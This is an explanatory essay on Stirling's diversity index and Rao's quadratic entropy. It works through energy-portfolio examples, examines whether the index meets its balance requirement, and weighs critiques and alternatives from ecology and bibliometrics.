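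Requirements 1 to 7 resemble conditions that earlier researchers set for particular measures. Weitzman, for instance, required that adding an exact twin of an existing species not increase diversity. Requirements 8 to 10 concern how people use a measure in a decision, and it is harder to prove that a measure meets them. Stirling presents the list as one possible set of desirable features, so someone with other purposes could add or drop requirements.

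None of the indices in Stirling's survey is fully satisfactory. The Shannon and Simpson-Gini indices leave out disparity, so they fail requirements 4, 5 and 7. Weitzman's measure leaves out the shares and fails requirement 3. An index that K. Junge proposed in psychology covers all three properties, but Stirling considers it complicated and too restrictive about what counts as a difference.

### The formula

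Stirling's proposal multiplies the disparity of each pair of options by their two shares and adds up the results:

D = Σ dᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of options i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the disparity between the two options. The sum covers each pair once, so n options give n(n − 1)/2 terms.

All three properties affect the result. Variety matters because each new option creates new pairs. Balance matters because the formula multiplies the two shares in each pair. Two options with half the portfolio each give a product of 0.25, whereas shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.09. The formula then weights each product by the disparity between the two options.

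An example with invented disparities shows how the formula compares a fossil-fuel system with a broader mix. Suppose the first system has four fossil options with equal shares and a disparity of 0.2 between every pair. Each of the six pairs contributes 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so D is 0.075. The second system has three options with equal shares, such as coal, nuclear power and wind, and a disparity of 0.9 between every pair. Each of the three pairs contributes 0.9 × ⅓ × ⅓ = 0.1, so D is 0.30. The second system is four times as diverse by this measure, though the Shannon and Simpson-Gini indices would both rank the first higher.

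This ranking holds over a wide range of disparities. With four options in equal shares, D is 0.375 times their common disparity, so the fossil fuels would tie only if each pair had a disparity of 0.8 instead of 0.2.

Stirling also considers a system that gets 90 per cent of its energy from one of three very different resources. He suggests that people might reasonably judge it less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar resources. If the two minor resources have 5 per cent each and all the disparities between the three are 0.9, D is about 0.083. An equal mix of three resources has a higher D as long as their common disparity is above about 0.25. Below that level, the lopsided system has the higher D, contrary to Stirling's suggestion.

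For given shares, D is highest when every disparity is 1. It then equals half the Simpson-Gini index, so it is 0.25 for two options with equal shares, 0.33 for three and 0.375 for four. It stays below 0.5 however many options there are. The score of 0.30 for coal, nuclear power and wind is therefore nine tenths of the maximum for three options with equal shares.

Relabelling half of the coal has no effect on D if the analyst gives the two coals zero disparity. Before the change, D is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times the disparity between coal and gas. Afterwards, each half of the coal forms a pair with gas, and each pair has a product of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. These products add up to 0.25 again, and the pair of coals contributes nothing. If the coals differ slightly, with a disparity of 0.05, the relabelling adds about 0.003 to D.

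This feature is useful in fields where official categories change. *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity* (Rafols and Meyer, 2009) measures how widely scientific articles draw on different disciplines. The database it used had a separate category for nanoscience and nanotechnology. By one measure of distance between disciplines, that category was only 0.035 away from general materials science, while materials science was 0.192 away from applied physics. Adding the nanoscience label could therefore raise an article's score only slightly.

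Rafols and Meyer also point out that disparities between categories don't account for divisions hidden inside a category. Suppose a system is half fossil fuel and half "renewables", with a disparity of 0.9 between them, so that D is 0.225. If the renewables are equal amounts of wind and solar, with a disparity of 0.6 between those two and 0.9 between each and fossil fuel, the correct figure is about 0.263. The formula can correct for categories that are too fine, provided that the analyst recognises them as near-duplicates, but not for categories that are too broad, because it contains no information about what is inside them. An analyst who is unsure whether to split a category should therefore split it and give the parts a low disparity.

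Stirling writes that D readily meets requirements 1 to 7, although it can fail the balance requirement when some options are more alike than others. He thinks it would be hard to imagine a simpler formula that could meet the same requirements. Meeting requirement 9, explicit weighting, involves extending the formula, and meeting requirement 10 involves a separate term for how well the options perform.

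### Changing the weight of each property

To let people vary the emphasis on the three properties, Stirling adds two exponents:

Δ = Σ (dᵢⱼ)^α (pᵢpⱼ)^β

The exponent α controls how much disparity counts, and β controls how much the shares count. Setting each to 0 or 1 gives four special cases. The table shows these cases for the system with four similar fossil fuels and the system with three dissimilar options.

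| α | β | What the sum becomes | Property, in Stirling's terms | Four similar options | Three dissimilar options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Number of pairs | Variety | 6 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | Half the Simpson-Gini index | Balance | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0 | Sum of disparities | Disparity | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1 | D | Diversity | 0.075 | 0.30 |

The formula's balance and disparity cases both depend partly on variety. Both of these systems have equal shares, so a measure of balance alone would score them the same, but the four options score higher because they form more pairs. The sum of disparities also grows with the number of options. Stirling acknowledges this by describing the two cases as "balance-weighted variety" and "disparity-weighted variety". To measure balance separately, an analyst can divide the Shannon index by the logarithm of the number of options. This gives 1 for any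 equal shares and 0.76 for the system with one share of 0.6 and four of 0.1.

Values of α and β between 0 and 1 can also change a ranking. Two equal options with a disparity of 1 have a D of 0.25, slightly more than the 0.233 of three equal options whose disparities are all 0.7. If α falls from 1 to 0.5, moderate disparities count for more, and the three options score higher, at 0.279 against 0.25. Lowering β likewise gives small options more weight. If all disparities are 1, the system with one share of 0.6 and four of 0.1 has a D of 0.30, less than the 0.33 for three equal shares. If β is lowered to 0.5, the system with five options scores higher, at 1.58 against 1.00. Choosing between Shannon and Simpson-Gini also means deciding how much small options should count, but β makes that decision explicit.

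When β is 0, shares have no influence, so an analyst must first remove any option that the portfolio does not contain, or it will count as much as the rest. When α is 0, disparities have no influence, so relabelling the coal raises the score again. Anyone who uses these variants should therefore choose the categories carefully, even though D itself is fairly insensitive to that choice.

Stirling calls Δ a "heuristic" because it is meant for exploring how conclusions depend on judgements. Once someone has chosen the exponents and disparities, it produces one number for each portfolio, like any other index. Someone with different views can enter different values, and the two can see whether they still disagree about which portfolio is more diverse. This is more transparent than a single fixed index, but it also gives advocates more settings to adjust to get the result they want, so an author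 should report results for a range of settings.

### Where the disparities come from

Some fields already have an accepted measure of difference, such as the genetic distance between species. In other fields, the analyst must construct one. Stirling treats each option as a point in a space whose dimensions are the options' attributes, and measures the disparity between two options as the distance between their points. An attribute can be a quantity, such as the size of a power station, or a yes-or-no feature, such as whether it burns fossil fuel.

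Take three invented power stations and two attributes. The coal station has a capacity of 1,100 megawatts and takes six years to build, the gas station has 600 megawatts and takes two years, and the wind farm has 100 megawatts and takes two years. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the attributes on a common scale, so that megawatts do not swamp years. One way is to give the lowest value 0 and the highest 1. Coal then has the scores 1 for size and 1 for building time, gas has 0.5 and 0, and wind has 0 and 0.
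2. Multiply each attribute by a weight for its importance. Here both weights are 1.
3. Measure the straight-line distance between each pair of points with Pythagoras's theorem. The distance between coal and gas is √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12. Coal and wind are about 1.41 apart, and gas and wind 0.5.
4. Divide by the largest distance, so that disparities run from 0 to 1. The results are 0.79 for coal and gas, 1 for coal and wind, and 0.35 for gas and wind.

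With equal shares, D for these three stations is about 0.24. Doubling the weight on size raises the disparity between gas and wind from 0.35 to 0.45 and lowers the disparity between coal and gas to 0.63, but D hardly changes. Analysts who disagree about the weights can therefore still agree on how diverse a portfolio is.

The common scale can make the disparity between two options depend on which others are under consideration. If the analyst adds a 3,100-megawatt tidal barrage to the candidates, the gap in size between gas and wind shrinks from 0.5 to 0.17, although neither station has changed. The analyst can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale before choosing the candidates.

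Stirling gives a much larger example for British electricity, with 29 options scored on 20 attributes. The attributes include whether generation is centralised, whether it burns fossil fuel, what kind of engineering it needs, whether its suppliers are concentrated and whether it requires new sites. Most of the scores are 0 or 1. Comparing the options directly would require 406 judgements, one for each pair. Scoring attributes takes 580 entries, but it makes the judgements consistent, and a critic can challenge a single entry instead of rejecting the whole set. The scores represent one hypothetical point of view and are not findings about the technologies.

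The list contains two entries for rooftop solar panels with identical attribute scores. Their disparity is zero, so moving part of the portfolio from one to the other leaves D unchanged. Disparities between other options can depend heavily on the weights. In his illustration, Stirling gives centralisation a weight of 48, fossil fuel a weight of 24, and no other attribute more than 12. If every score is multiplied by its weight before distances are measured, an existing gas power station is about 36 units from an existing nuclear station and about 54 units from small gas-fired generators in homes. With equal weights, the gas station is instead closer to the household generators (2.4) than to the nuclear station (2.8).

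Either set of weights can be right, depending on what might go wrong, as in the cooling-water example. A failure of gas supplies would stop both the gas station and the household generators, while a failure of the national transmission grid would cut off both the gas station and the nuclear station. A heavy weight on centralisation also makes sense for someone who worries about large, centrally run systems in general.

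Using several overlapping attributes can have the same effect as giving one attribute a heavy weight. In Stirling's illustration, nuclear stations score 1 for nuclear engineering, special regulation, waste handling and specialised infrastructure, which tend to go together. An analyst who lists these separately will place nuclear further from the other technologies than one who combines them into a single attribute. Checking for overlap is therefore as necessary as debating the weights.

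Stirling chose straight-line distances partly because they assume less about how categories differ than the main alternative, Weitzman's measure. That measure works best when the categories form a family tree, in which the distance between two species depends on how long ago their last common ancestor lived. In such a tree, two close relatives are equally far from any more distant species. Technologies have no such ancestry to determine their distances. A household gas generator resembles a gas power station in its fuel and a rooftop solar panel in its size and location. A tree would have to group it with one and ignore its resemblance to the other.

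A more flexible geometry still requires judgement. Rafols and Meyer call the choice of distance "inevitably value laden", even though they could calculate theirs from citation patterns. Someone must first decide what the distances should represent, and citation data cannot determine whether citation is the right basis for comparing disciplines.

### Rao's earlier version

The statistician C. R. Rao (1980) had already derived essentially the same formula in a technical report, *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients*, which he published as a journal article in 1982. Rao started with any non-negative measure of the difference between two individuals that is the same in both directions, and defined a population's diversity as the average difference between two individuals drawn from it at random.

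In the system with four equal fossil fuels, two random units come from different fuels with probability 0.75. Any two of the fuels differ by 0.2, so the average difference is 0.15. This is twice the D of 0.075, because Rao's average counts every pair in both orders. If all distinct types differ by 1, the average difference becomes the Simpson-Gini index, which Rao presented as a special case. He also proved that this index is essentially the only one that satisfies a certain set of conditions, including treating all categories alike and being highest when shares are equal.

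Rao was interested in anthropology and genetics, where researchers want to know how much of a species' diversity lies within populations and how much between them. His measure can make this split exactly. Suppose a country has two equally large regions, one running entirely on coal and the other entirely on wind, and the disparity between coal and wind is 0.9. The national average difference is 0.45, all of it between regions. If each region instead used coal and wind equally, the national figure would still be 0.45, but all of it would lie within regions. The split requires a measure of difference under which a merged population is never less diverse than its parts are on average, and straight-line distances meet this condition. Rao also found that the proportion of diversity between populations depends on which index researchers use.

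In an endnote to the 2007 paper, Stirling explains that he learned of this work from his colleague Ismael Rafols after the journal had accepted the article, and he credits Rao with an early and rigorous derivation under somewhat different criteria. The basic formula is therefore Rao's. Stirling contributed the account of diversity as variety, balance and disparity, the ten requirements, the version with exponents, and the proposal to use the measure for choosing among technologies and policies.

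The formula's name varies between fields. Ecologists call it Rao's quadratic entropy, "quadratic" because it multiplies shares in pairs. Oksanen (2024), in *Rao Standardization*, describes it as perhaps the most common measure of diversity in the traits or evolutionary relationships of species. Rafols and Meyer called it the "Stirling index" while noting the ecologists' term. Researchers who study science and its publications now often combine the two names as "Rao-Stirling diversity", as Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018) do in *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals*. Leydesdorff and colleagues report that the formula sometimes gives anomalous results, which they attribute to its mixing of variety with balance.

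Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because papers count pairs differently. Rafols and Meyer count each pair in both orders, as Rao did, so their formula gives twice the value of Stirling's D for the same shares and disparities. Portfolios rank the same under both formulas, but a score of 0.15 under Rafols and Meyer's formula represents the same diversity as a score of 0.075 under Stirling's.

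## Does the formula measure diversity correctly?

Stirling's claim that D meets the first seven of his ten requirements can be checked with arithmetic. A single option forms no pairs, so D is zero (requirement 1). If all disparities are zero, every term in the sum is zero, so D is too (5). With n options in equal shares and a common disparity d, D equals d(n − 1)/(2n), which rises with n (2). Splitting an option into identical parts leaves D unchanged, as in the relabelled coal example (7). The formula works with any table of disparities, so users can apply any view of which differences matter that they can state pair by pair (6).

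Stirling words requirement 4 in terms of total disparity, and D can fall when that total rises, although it does rise if one disparity increases and the others stay the same. For example, if three options have shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 and are all 0.5 apart, D is 0.146. If the two large options become more alike (0.2) and the small one becomes more distinct from both (0.7), the total rises from 1.5 to 1.6, but D falls to 0.104. That fall seems right because the two large options make up 90 per cent of the portfolio, so the problem is more with the wording of the requirement than with the formula.

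Requirement 3 is that, for a given variety and disparity, the measure rises with balance and peaks at equal shares. D fails it.

### Three options on a line

Suppose three power stations differ only in size, and the medium one is halfway between the others. The disparity is 1 between the medium station and each of the others, and 2 between the smallest and the largest.

| Shares (small, medium, large) | Calculation | D |
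|---|---|---|
| One third each | (1 + 1 + 2) × ⅑ | 0.444 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1 × 0.08 + 1 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 2 × 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the medium station has a share m and the other two divide the rest equally, D is (1 − m²)/2. D rises as m falls, so it is highest when the medium station is closed. The same happens with any number of options on a line. Each gap between neighbouring options contributes its length times the share of the portfolio on one side times the share on the other, and D is the sum of these contributions. Each contribution is greatest when half the portfolio lies on either side of the gap, so D is highest with half the portfolio at each end of the line and nothing between.

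The problem also occurs, in a milder form, when the options do not lie on a line. With equal shares, the coal station, gas station and wind farm from the earlier disparity calculation have a D of 0.238. Dropping gas and splitting the portfolio between coal and wind raises D to 0.25. D reaches its maximum, about 0.255, with 46 per cent coal, 41 per cent wind and only 13 per cent gas.

Ecologists had found this behaviour in Rao's version of the formula before Stirling published his. *Rao's quadratic entropy as a measure of functional diversity* used a real data set to show that the mix of species with the highest score often gives some species zero abundance, and noted that the score may fall when the number of species rises. It still judged the index better than its rivals, because the index included abundances and more than one trait. In studies of science, Rousseau's *The repeat rate* (2018)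 similarly concluded that the index is an acceptable measure of diversity, although it doesn't meet the "monotonicity of balance" requirement.

Whether the mix with the highest D leaves out any options depends on the geometry of the disparities, which Sandrine Pavoine, Sébastien Ollier and Dominique Pontier studied in 2005. If the disparities come from a family tree, that mix includes every option. For example, two kinds of coal might be 0.2 apart and each 1 away from wind. D is then highest with 47 per cent wind and 26 per cent of each coal. If the disparities are straight-line distances, which Stirling preferred because technologies have no family tree, the mix with the highest D can leave some options out.

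More than one portfolio can also have the highest score, as *Biological diversity* states in its full title. Suppose four options sit at the corners of a square and distance is measured along its sides, so that neighbours are 1 apart and opposite corners are 2 apart. D reaches its maximum of 0.5 when all four options have equal shares, but also when two opposite corners have half each. The score alone therefore gives a planner no reason to prefer four technologies to two.

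### Is this a fault?

D is half the average difference between two units drawn at random from the portfolio, and moving resources from the middle to the ends increases that average. If size is the only difference that matters, moving them can be sensible. Suppose an unforeseen event disables every station above a certain size, or every station below it. A portfolio split equally between small and large stations loses half its output wherever the threshold falls between the two sizes, whereas one split equally among small, medium and large stations could lose two thirds.

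Other surprises favour the three-way split. If a hidden defect disables one type of station, equal thirds lose a third of their output and the two-way split loses half. D ranks the portfolios correctly when a threat spreads along attributes the planner has measured, but wrongly when it hits a single option for a reason nobody recorded. Stirling recommends diversity for cases of ignorance, where such unrecorded threats are hard to rule out.

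The failure is not specific to D, because no formula can meet requirements 3 and 7 as Stirling words them. Under requirement 3, a system that is half coal and half gas is more diverse than one that is two thirds coal and one third gas. If we relabel half the coal in each system as a second type, identical to the first, requirement 7 allows neither score to change, so the half-and-half system must stay ahead. But its shares are now 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, while the other system's are a third each, so under requirement 3 the other system must score higher. The two requirements contradict each other unless requirement 3 applies only to options that are all equally different, and D meets that weaker version.

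A planner who wants to keep the middle option can add a constant to the disparity of every pair of truly distinct options, as an allowance for differences nobody has listed. Adding 1 in the example gives disparities of 2, 2 and 3, and D is then highest at shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. However, an advocate who can pass off two versions of a technology as truly distinct will gain from the constant. The planner can also lower Stirling's exponent α. With α at 0.5, the best share for the medium station is about 23 per cent.

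### From scores to numbers of kinds

D also has an awkward scale. With equal shares and every disparity at 1, ten options score 0.45 and twenty score 0.475, so doubling the number of wholly different options raises the score by less than 6 per cent.

Leinster and Cobbold deal with this in *Measuring diversity* by extending Hill's effective number to options that are partly alike. If disparity d runs from 0 to 1, the similarity of two options is 1 − d. Two units drawn at random have an average disparity of 2D, so their average similarity is 1 − 2D. The effective number is the reciprocal, 1/(1 − 2D). For ten equally common and wholly different options it is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and for twenty it is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Ricotta and Szeidl also extended effective numbers to Rao's index in *Diversity partitioning of Rao's quadratic entropy*. Zhang, Rousseau and Glänzel proposed the conversion for research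 on interdisciplinarity in 2016.

The conversion never changes which portfolio ranks higher, because 1/(1 − 2D) rises whenever D does, but it does change the measured size of the difference between portfolios. The four similar fossil fuels have a D of 0.075, which converts to 1.18 effective options. The mix of coal, nuclear power and wind has a D of 0.30, which converts to 2.5. The mix therefore has four times the D of the fossil fuels but only about twice the effective number of options.

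Ratios of effective numbers have a clear meaning because of a property that Leinster and Cobbold call replication. If two equally large electricity systems have nothing in common and each has an effective number of 2.5, the merged system has an effective number of 5, while D rises only from 0.30 to 0.40.

These effective numbers depend on what a disparity of 1 means, and it has to mean "nothing in common". On the line with disparities of 1, 1 and 2, the two-station portfolio has a D of 0.5, and the conversion divides by zero. Halving the disparities solves this, and the three portfolios in the table then have effective numbers of 1.8, 1.92 and 2. Dividing by the largest disparity in the comparison, as in the earlier example with three power stations, can also mislead. If a planner compared the four fossil fuels only with one another and rescaled their disparities from 0.2 to 1, the effective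 number would rise from 1.18 to 4. Here too, fixing the scale before choosing the options avoids the problem.

Leinster and Cobbold's general formula also has a parameter, q. The higher q is, the less weight rare options get. If zᵢ is the average similarity between option i and a unit drawn at random, the effective number is (Σ pᵢzᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)). At q = 2 this equals 1/(1 − 2D). If the options have nothing in common, zᵢ equals pᵢ and the formula becomes Hill's family of indices.

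D therefore fixes q at 2, and the choice can matter. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) describes a community that loses some species but becomes better balanced. Its diversity falls when measured at q = 0 but rises when measured in the limit as q approaches infinity. Leydesdorff and colleagues point out that in 1998 Stirling found good reasons to prefer the Shannon index (q = 1) for combining variety and balance, though he later built D on the Simpson index. Leinster and Cobbold advise plotting the effective number for every q and checking whether the curves of two communities cross. Among 16 sites on the Norwegian seabed, the curves crossed for at least 53 of the 120 pairs, even before similarity was taken into account.

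### How much does the choice of distance matter?

One of Leinster and Cobbold's examples shows a ranking that reverses. It uses counts of six butterfly species in the canopy and the understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador, 196 butterflies in the canopy and 82 below. Three of the species belong to the genus *Memphis*, which accounts for 142 of the canopy butterflies and 34 of those below. Leinster and Cobbold compared the two communities while treating all species as wholly different, and again with a similarity of 0.5 between species of the same genus. Their counts give these results at q = 2:

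| Disparity within a genus | Canopy: D | Canopy: effective number | Understorey: D | Understorey: effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.364 | 3.68 | 0.344 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.294 | 2.43 | 0.324 | 2.84 |

They concede that 0.5 is arbitrary. But the ranking changes at a disparity of about 0.8, so anyone who thinks that two *Memphis* species share more than a fifth of what matters will find the understorey more diverse. Reporting where the ranking changes is more useful than defending one exact value, because readers can often judge whether the disparity is above or below 0.8 without being able to give a figure. Treating the species as wholly different also means choosing a disparity, and that choice is less plausible than 0.5.

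In another example, Leinster and Cobbold compared gut microbes from a lean child and an overweight mother. The child's community was more diverse only at low values of q when they treated all microbes as wholly different, but at every q when they took genetic similarity into account. With genetic similarity included, both effective numbers were below 1.3, even though each sample contained a great many distinct sequences, because most of the microbes' DNA was alike. Two communities can therefore have nearly the same score even when they differ considerably in what a researcher cares about.

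In some data, disparity makes little difference to measured diversity. *Can Technology Life-Cycles Be Indicated by Diversity in Patent Classifications?* (2014) followed 419 American patents on one solar-cell material from 1975 to 2012. Their Rao-Stirling diversity rose and fell in cycles, and an index of variety and balance alone showed the same cycles. Including disparity only made the swings smaller, and the results were similar for eight other technologies.

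*Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (Leydesdorff, 2018) reports a similar pattern for the patents of twenty cities across 654 classes. Rao-Stirling scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the Shannon index, which does not include disparity. High and low disparities may largely average out across hundreds of classes. A portfolio of six or twelve technologies is closer to the butterfly case, where one cluster of similar options can decide the ranking, so the distances between technologies will probably matter.

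### Measuring the properties separately

Researchers who study scientific publications disagree about whether D includes balance at all. *Betweenness and Diversity in Journal Citation Networks as Measures of Interdisciplinarity* (2017) described the formula as combining variety and disparity but leaving out balance. Leydesdorff argued that D has two factors, the Simpson index and disparity, and that two factors cannot cover three concepts. This argument is weak because one factor can reflect more than one concept, as the Simpson index reflects both variety and balance. D also gives each pair's disparity its own weight, so it is not the Simpson index multiplied by a separate disparity score.

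In a comparison of cities based on patents granted in 2016, Rao-Stirling scores ranged from 0.50 for Wageningen to 0.83 for Paris, and Rotterdam and Jerusalem ranked above Shanghai and Beijing. Leydesdorff found this counter-intuitive and proposed multiplying three separate measures: the share of all possible classes in which a city has patents, the Gini coefficient (also used to measure income inequality), and the average disparity between the classes present. On the new measure, scores ranged from 0.03 for Marseille to 0.74 for Shanghai, and Rotterdam dropped to sixteenth.

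The wider spread came mostly from counting classes. The new measure correlated at 0.99 with variety alone and only 0.42 with Rao-Stirling diversity. A city with more patents will usually have patents in more classes, so the ranking may largely reflect size. The formula also treated less equal shares as more balanced, because the Gini coefficient rises as shares become less equal.

Leydesdorff and colleagues corrected this in the version they called DIV:

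DIV = (n/N) × (1 − Gini) × average disparity

Here n is the number of types present and N the number possible. To support the approach, they again cited Shanghai in first place and Rotterdam in sixteenth, but those positions come from the earlier formula. They then applied DIV to citations among 11,487 journals and reported that it was better than Rao-Stirling diversity at separating the journals that draw on many fields from those that many fields cite. They were dissatisfied with the older measure partly because it ranked their own field's journal, *Scientometrics*, 70th of 86 for the diversity of the journals citing it. Experts' surprise at a ranking is a reason to re-examine the measure, but without an independent standard of diversity, we cannot tell from that surprise which ranking is right.

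Rousseau (2023), in *Loet Leydesdorff, interdisciplinariedad y diversidad*, revisits three objections he had made to DIV. The first is that N is often unknown, as when biologists survey a site without a complete list of species. The second is that DIV is not an effective number, because it depends on N and on terms between 0 and 1, so percentage changes in it mean little. The third is that DIV uses only the average of the disparities, so its value does not depend on which options are large.

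This last objection is the most damaging for anyone choosing a portfolio. Suppose hard coal and lignite have a disparity of 0.1, and wind has a disparity of 0.9 from each. One portfolio has 45 per cent of each coal and 10 per cent wind. The other has 45 per cent hard coal, 10 per cent lignite and 45 per cent wind. DIV gives both the same score because they have the same number of types, Gini coefficient and average disparity. D is 0.10 for the first and 0.23 for the second.

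Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann, in *Diversity Measurement*, accepted that their measure loses this information. They considered restoring the shares to the disparity term, but that would count balance twice. They settled on DIV*, which is DIV multiplied by N. Multiplying by N removes the need to know N and gives the right effective number when all options are equal and completely different.

DIV* does meet the requirement that diversity rise with balance when variety and disparity stay the same. By the argument about relabelled coal, it must then be sensitive to labels, and it is. Let the disparity between coal and gas be 1, and relabel half the coal as an identical second type:

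| System | D, before and after | DIV* before | DIV* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half coal, half gas | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Two thirds coal, one third gas | 0.22 | 1.67 | 2.00 |

The new label reverses the ranking. In electricity policy, this is a worse fault than failing to peak at equal shares, because advocates can choose the categories. It may be tolerable in bibliometrics, where a database fixes the categories for everyone.

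In his 2023 article, Rousseau also withdraws his support for the Gini term, which he had helped to justify in 1998. Anne Chao and Carlo Ricotta had argued in 2019 that the range of a balance measure should not depend on the number of types. The lowest possible value of 1 − Gini is 1/n, so two options with shares of 99 and 1 per cent score 0.51, as if they were moderately balanced. Rousseau suggests replacements such as (1/Σp² − 1)/(n − 1), which gives 0.02 for the same shares. He calls the resulting product, DIV**, the best measure for now. DIV** still uses the plain average of the disparities, so his own objection about which options are large applies to it too.

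Rüdiger Mutz has asked whether the three measures should be multiplied or added. A product is zero when all the options are identical, as it must be under Stirling's fifth requirement. A plain sum would be above zero for four identical options, because it would still include their number and balance. The choice matters less if the logarithms of the measures are added, because that sum is the logarithm of the product and so ranks portfolios the same way. The Shannon index is already a sum of this kind. For one share of 0.6 and four of 0.1, it is 1.23, which is 1.61 for having five options minus 0.38 for their imbalance. The effective number of options, 3.41, is the corresponding product, 5 × 0.68.

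### Features shared by more than two options

*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) objects that no measure built on pairwise scores can show whether several options are alike in the same respect or in different respects. For example, two electricity systems might each have three power stations with equal shares, where each station depends on two things. In the first system, all three stations use the same river and each has its own fuel. In the second, stations 1 and 2 share a river, stations 2 and 3 share a port, and stations 1 and 3 share a transmission line. In both systems, any two stations have exactly one dependency in common, so every disparity is 0.5 and D is 0.167. But a drought could stop all three stations in the first system, while no single failure could stop more than two in the second.

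The proposed remedy is to record the features themselves and measure how much the options' features overlap. The method adapts beta diversity, an ecological measure of how much species differ from place to place, and interprets the result as a number of "compositional units". An "ABC decomposition" then splits the result into variety, balance and disparity. The paper applies the method to American industries, comparing them by the occupations of their workers.

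Recording features does distinguish the two sets of power stations, but not necessarily as a planner would want. The usual Shannon form of beta diversity divides the effective number of features in the whole system by the effective number in a typical part. It gives 1.73 for the stations on one river and 1.5 for the others, because the first system has four different features and the second has only three. The higher score goes to the system that a single drought could shut down. A planner worried about total failure would do better to look directly for features that every option shares.

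### What Stirling's reply concedes

Stirling expected disagreement about how to combine the properties. In the 2007 paper he writes of "the futility of seeking to derive a single definitive diversity index" and offers his formula as a heuristic. This is a good answer to critics who would give the three properties other weights, since they can do so by changing the exponents. It also fits the evidence that reasonable measures give conflicting results for real communities.

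Varying the settings changes the results but does not resolve the formula's proven failure to meet requirement 3. Each choice produces an index with its own mathematical properties. With β at 1, equal shares are certain to score highest only if α is 0, and then the formula ignores disparity altogether. The conflict between balance and insensitivity to labels therefore remains.

Anyone who replies this way also concedes that a single score cannot settle whether one technology contributes more to diversity than another. A comparison can be informative if it holds across a wide range of settings, as it does when the mix of coal, nuclear power and wind scores higher than the four fossil fuels. If a ranking flips within the range of settings that reasonable people would accept, as it might for the butterflies, the analyst should report that those people disagree about the ranking.

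Stirling's original purpose included judging what a government was paying for diversity, which requires a unit of diversity. Suppose one programme spends £100 million to go from one kind of power station to two, and another spends the same to go from ten kinds to twenty, with equal shares and wholly different kinds throughout. The first programme costs £400 million per unit of D, compared with £4 billion for the second. Per effective kind added, the first costs £100 million and the second £10 million. Both scales always rank portfolios in the same order of diversity, but the first programme is better value when measured by D and the second is better value when measured by effective kinds.

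## How is diversity weighed against performance, and how far does this differ from mean-variance analysis?

A price per unit of diversity is useful only to someone who knows what a unit is worth to them. Stirling therefore puts diversity on the same scale as everything else a decision maker wants from a portfolio. In the 2007 paper, the value of a portfolio is the average performance of its options plus a bonus for diversity. In its simplest form, the value function is:

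V = Σ rᵢpᵢ + δD

Here rᵢ is the performance score of option i, pᵢ is its share and D is the diversity measure. The diversity weight, δ, is how much performance the decision maker will give up for one more unit of D.

### Scoring performance

Stirling illustrates the function with a stretch of countryside that planners can divide among four habitats: arable farmland, closely grazed grassland, mixed woodland and flower meadow. The analyst scores each habitat from 0 to 1 on six criteria, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds the results. Arable land scores 1 for economic value, which has a weight of 12, and 0.5 for its benefit to each of two rare species, which have weights of 4 and 2. Its total performance score is therefore 12 + 2 + 1 = 15. The totals for the other habitats are 13 for grassland, 6 for woodland and 5 for meadow. The figures are hypothetical and represent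 one point of view.

Adding up weighted scores lets a good result on one criterion make up for a bad result on another, which some people do not accept. The interview method that Yoshizawa and colleagues used lets a participant rule out an option on principle. In their worked example, a specialist excludes nuclear power because its worst possible accident would exceed her limit on deaths and costs.

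If δ is zero, the highest-scoring option makes up the whole portfolio, or as much of it as physical limits allow. Raising δ adds lower-scoring options. In the 1998 paper, Stirling calls the resulting loss of average performance the "diversity premium", a term from energy economics.

### The case of two options

With two options, anyone can work out the best portfolio by hand. Let g be the gap between their performance scores, d their disparity and p the share of the better one. Apart from a constant, the value of the portfolio is gp + δdp(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share:

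p = ½ + g/(2δd)

If this is more than 1, the better option makes up the whole portfolio. The results below are for a performance gap of 0.2 and a disparity of 0.8.

| δ | Share of the better option | Performance given up | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 56.25% | 0.088 | 0.197 |
| Rising without limit | Approaches 50% | Approaches 0.1 | Approaches 0.2 |

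The first small share of the worse option lowers performance by 0.2 per unit of share and raises D by 0.8 per unit, so the option stays out until 0.8δ exceeds 0.2, which happens when δ passes 0.25. More generally, a portfolio held entirely in the best option should start to diversify when δ exceeds another option's performance gap divided by its disparity from the best. A slightly worse option can therefore enter before a much worse one that is more distinctive, and a distinctive option can enter before one that scores better but is similar to the best.

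A value of δ is meaningful only relative to the scales used for performance and diversity, so a δ from one study can't be reused in another without checking both scales. Scoring performance out of 100 instead of out of 1 multiplies the δ needed for the same trade-off by 100, and counting each pair of options in both orders, as Rafols and Meyer do, halves it.

In his 1994 work on electricity, Stirling had used the Shannon index in place of D. Each option's best share is then proportional to exp(rᵢ/δ), so every option on the list gets some share as soon as δ is above zero, however badly it performs. The shares also depend on how the options are divided and named. If two options differ in performance by 0.2 and δ is 0.5, the better one receives 60 per cent. Splitting the worse option into two identical ones with different names cuts the better option's share to 43 per cent, whereas with D the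 split would not change it.

Stirling wrote in 1998 that he could not find a similar formula for his own measure, but this is less of an obstacle than he suggests. Once the analyst knows which options have a share above zero, the best shares solve a set of linear equations. Standard software for quadratic optimisation can quickly find which options to leave out.

### Reading off a range of portfolios

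Stirling raises δ from zero towards infinity and records the best portfolio at each value, rather than asking the analyst to find the right δ. He calls the resulting systems "conditionally optimal". Each is the best only for someone who accepts the scores, the disparities and that value of δ.

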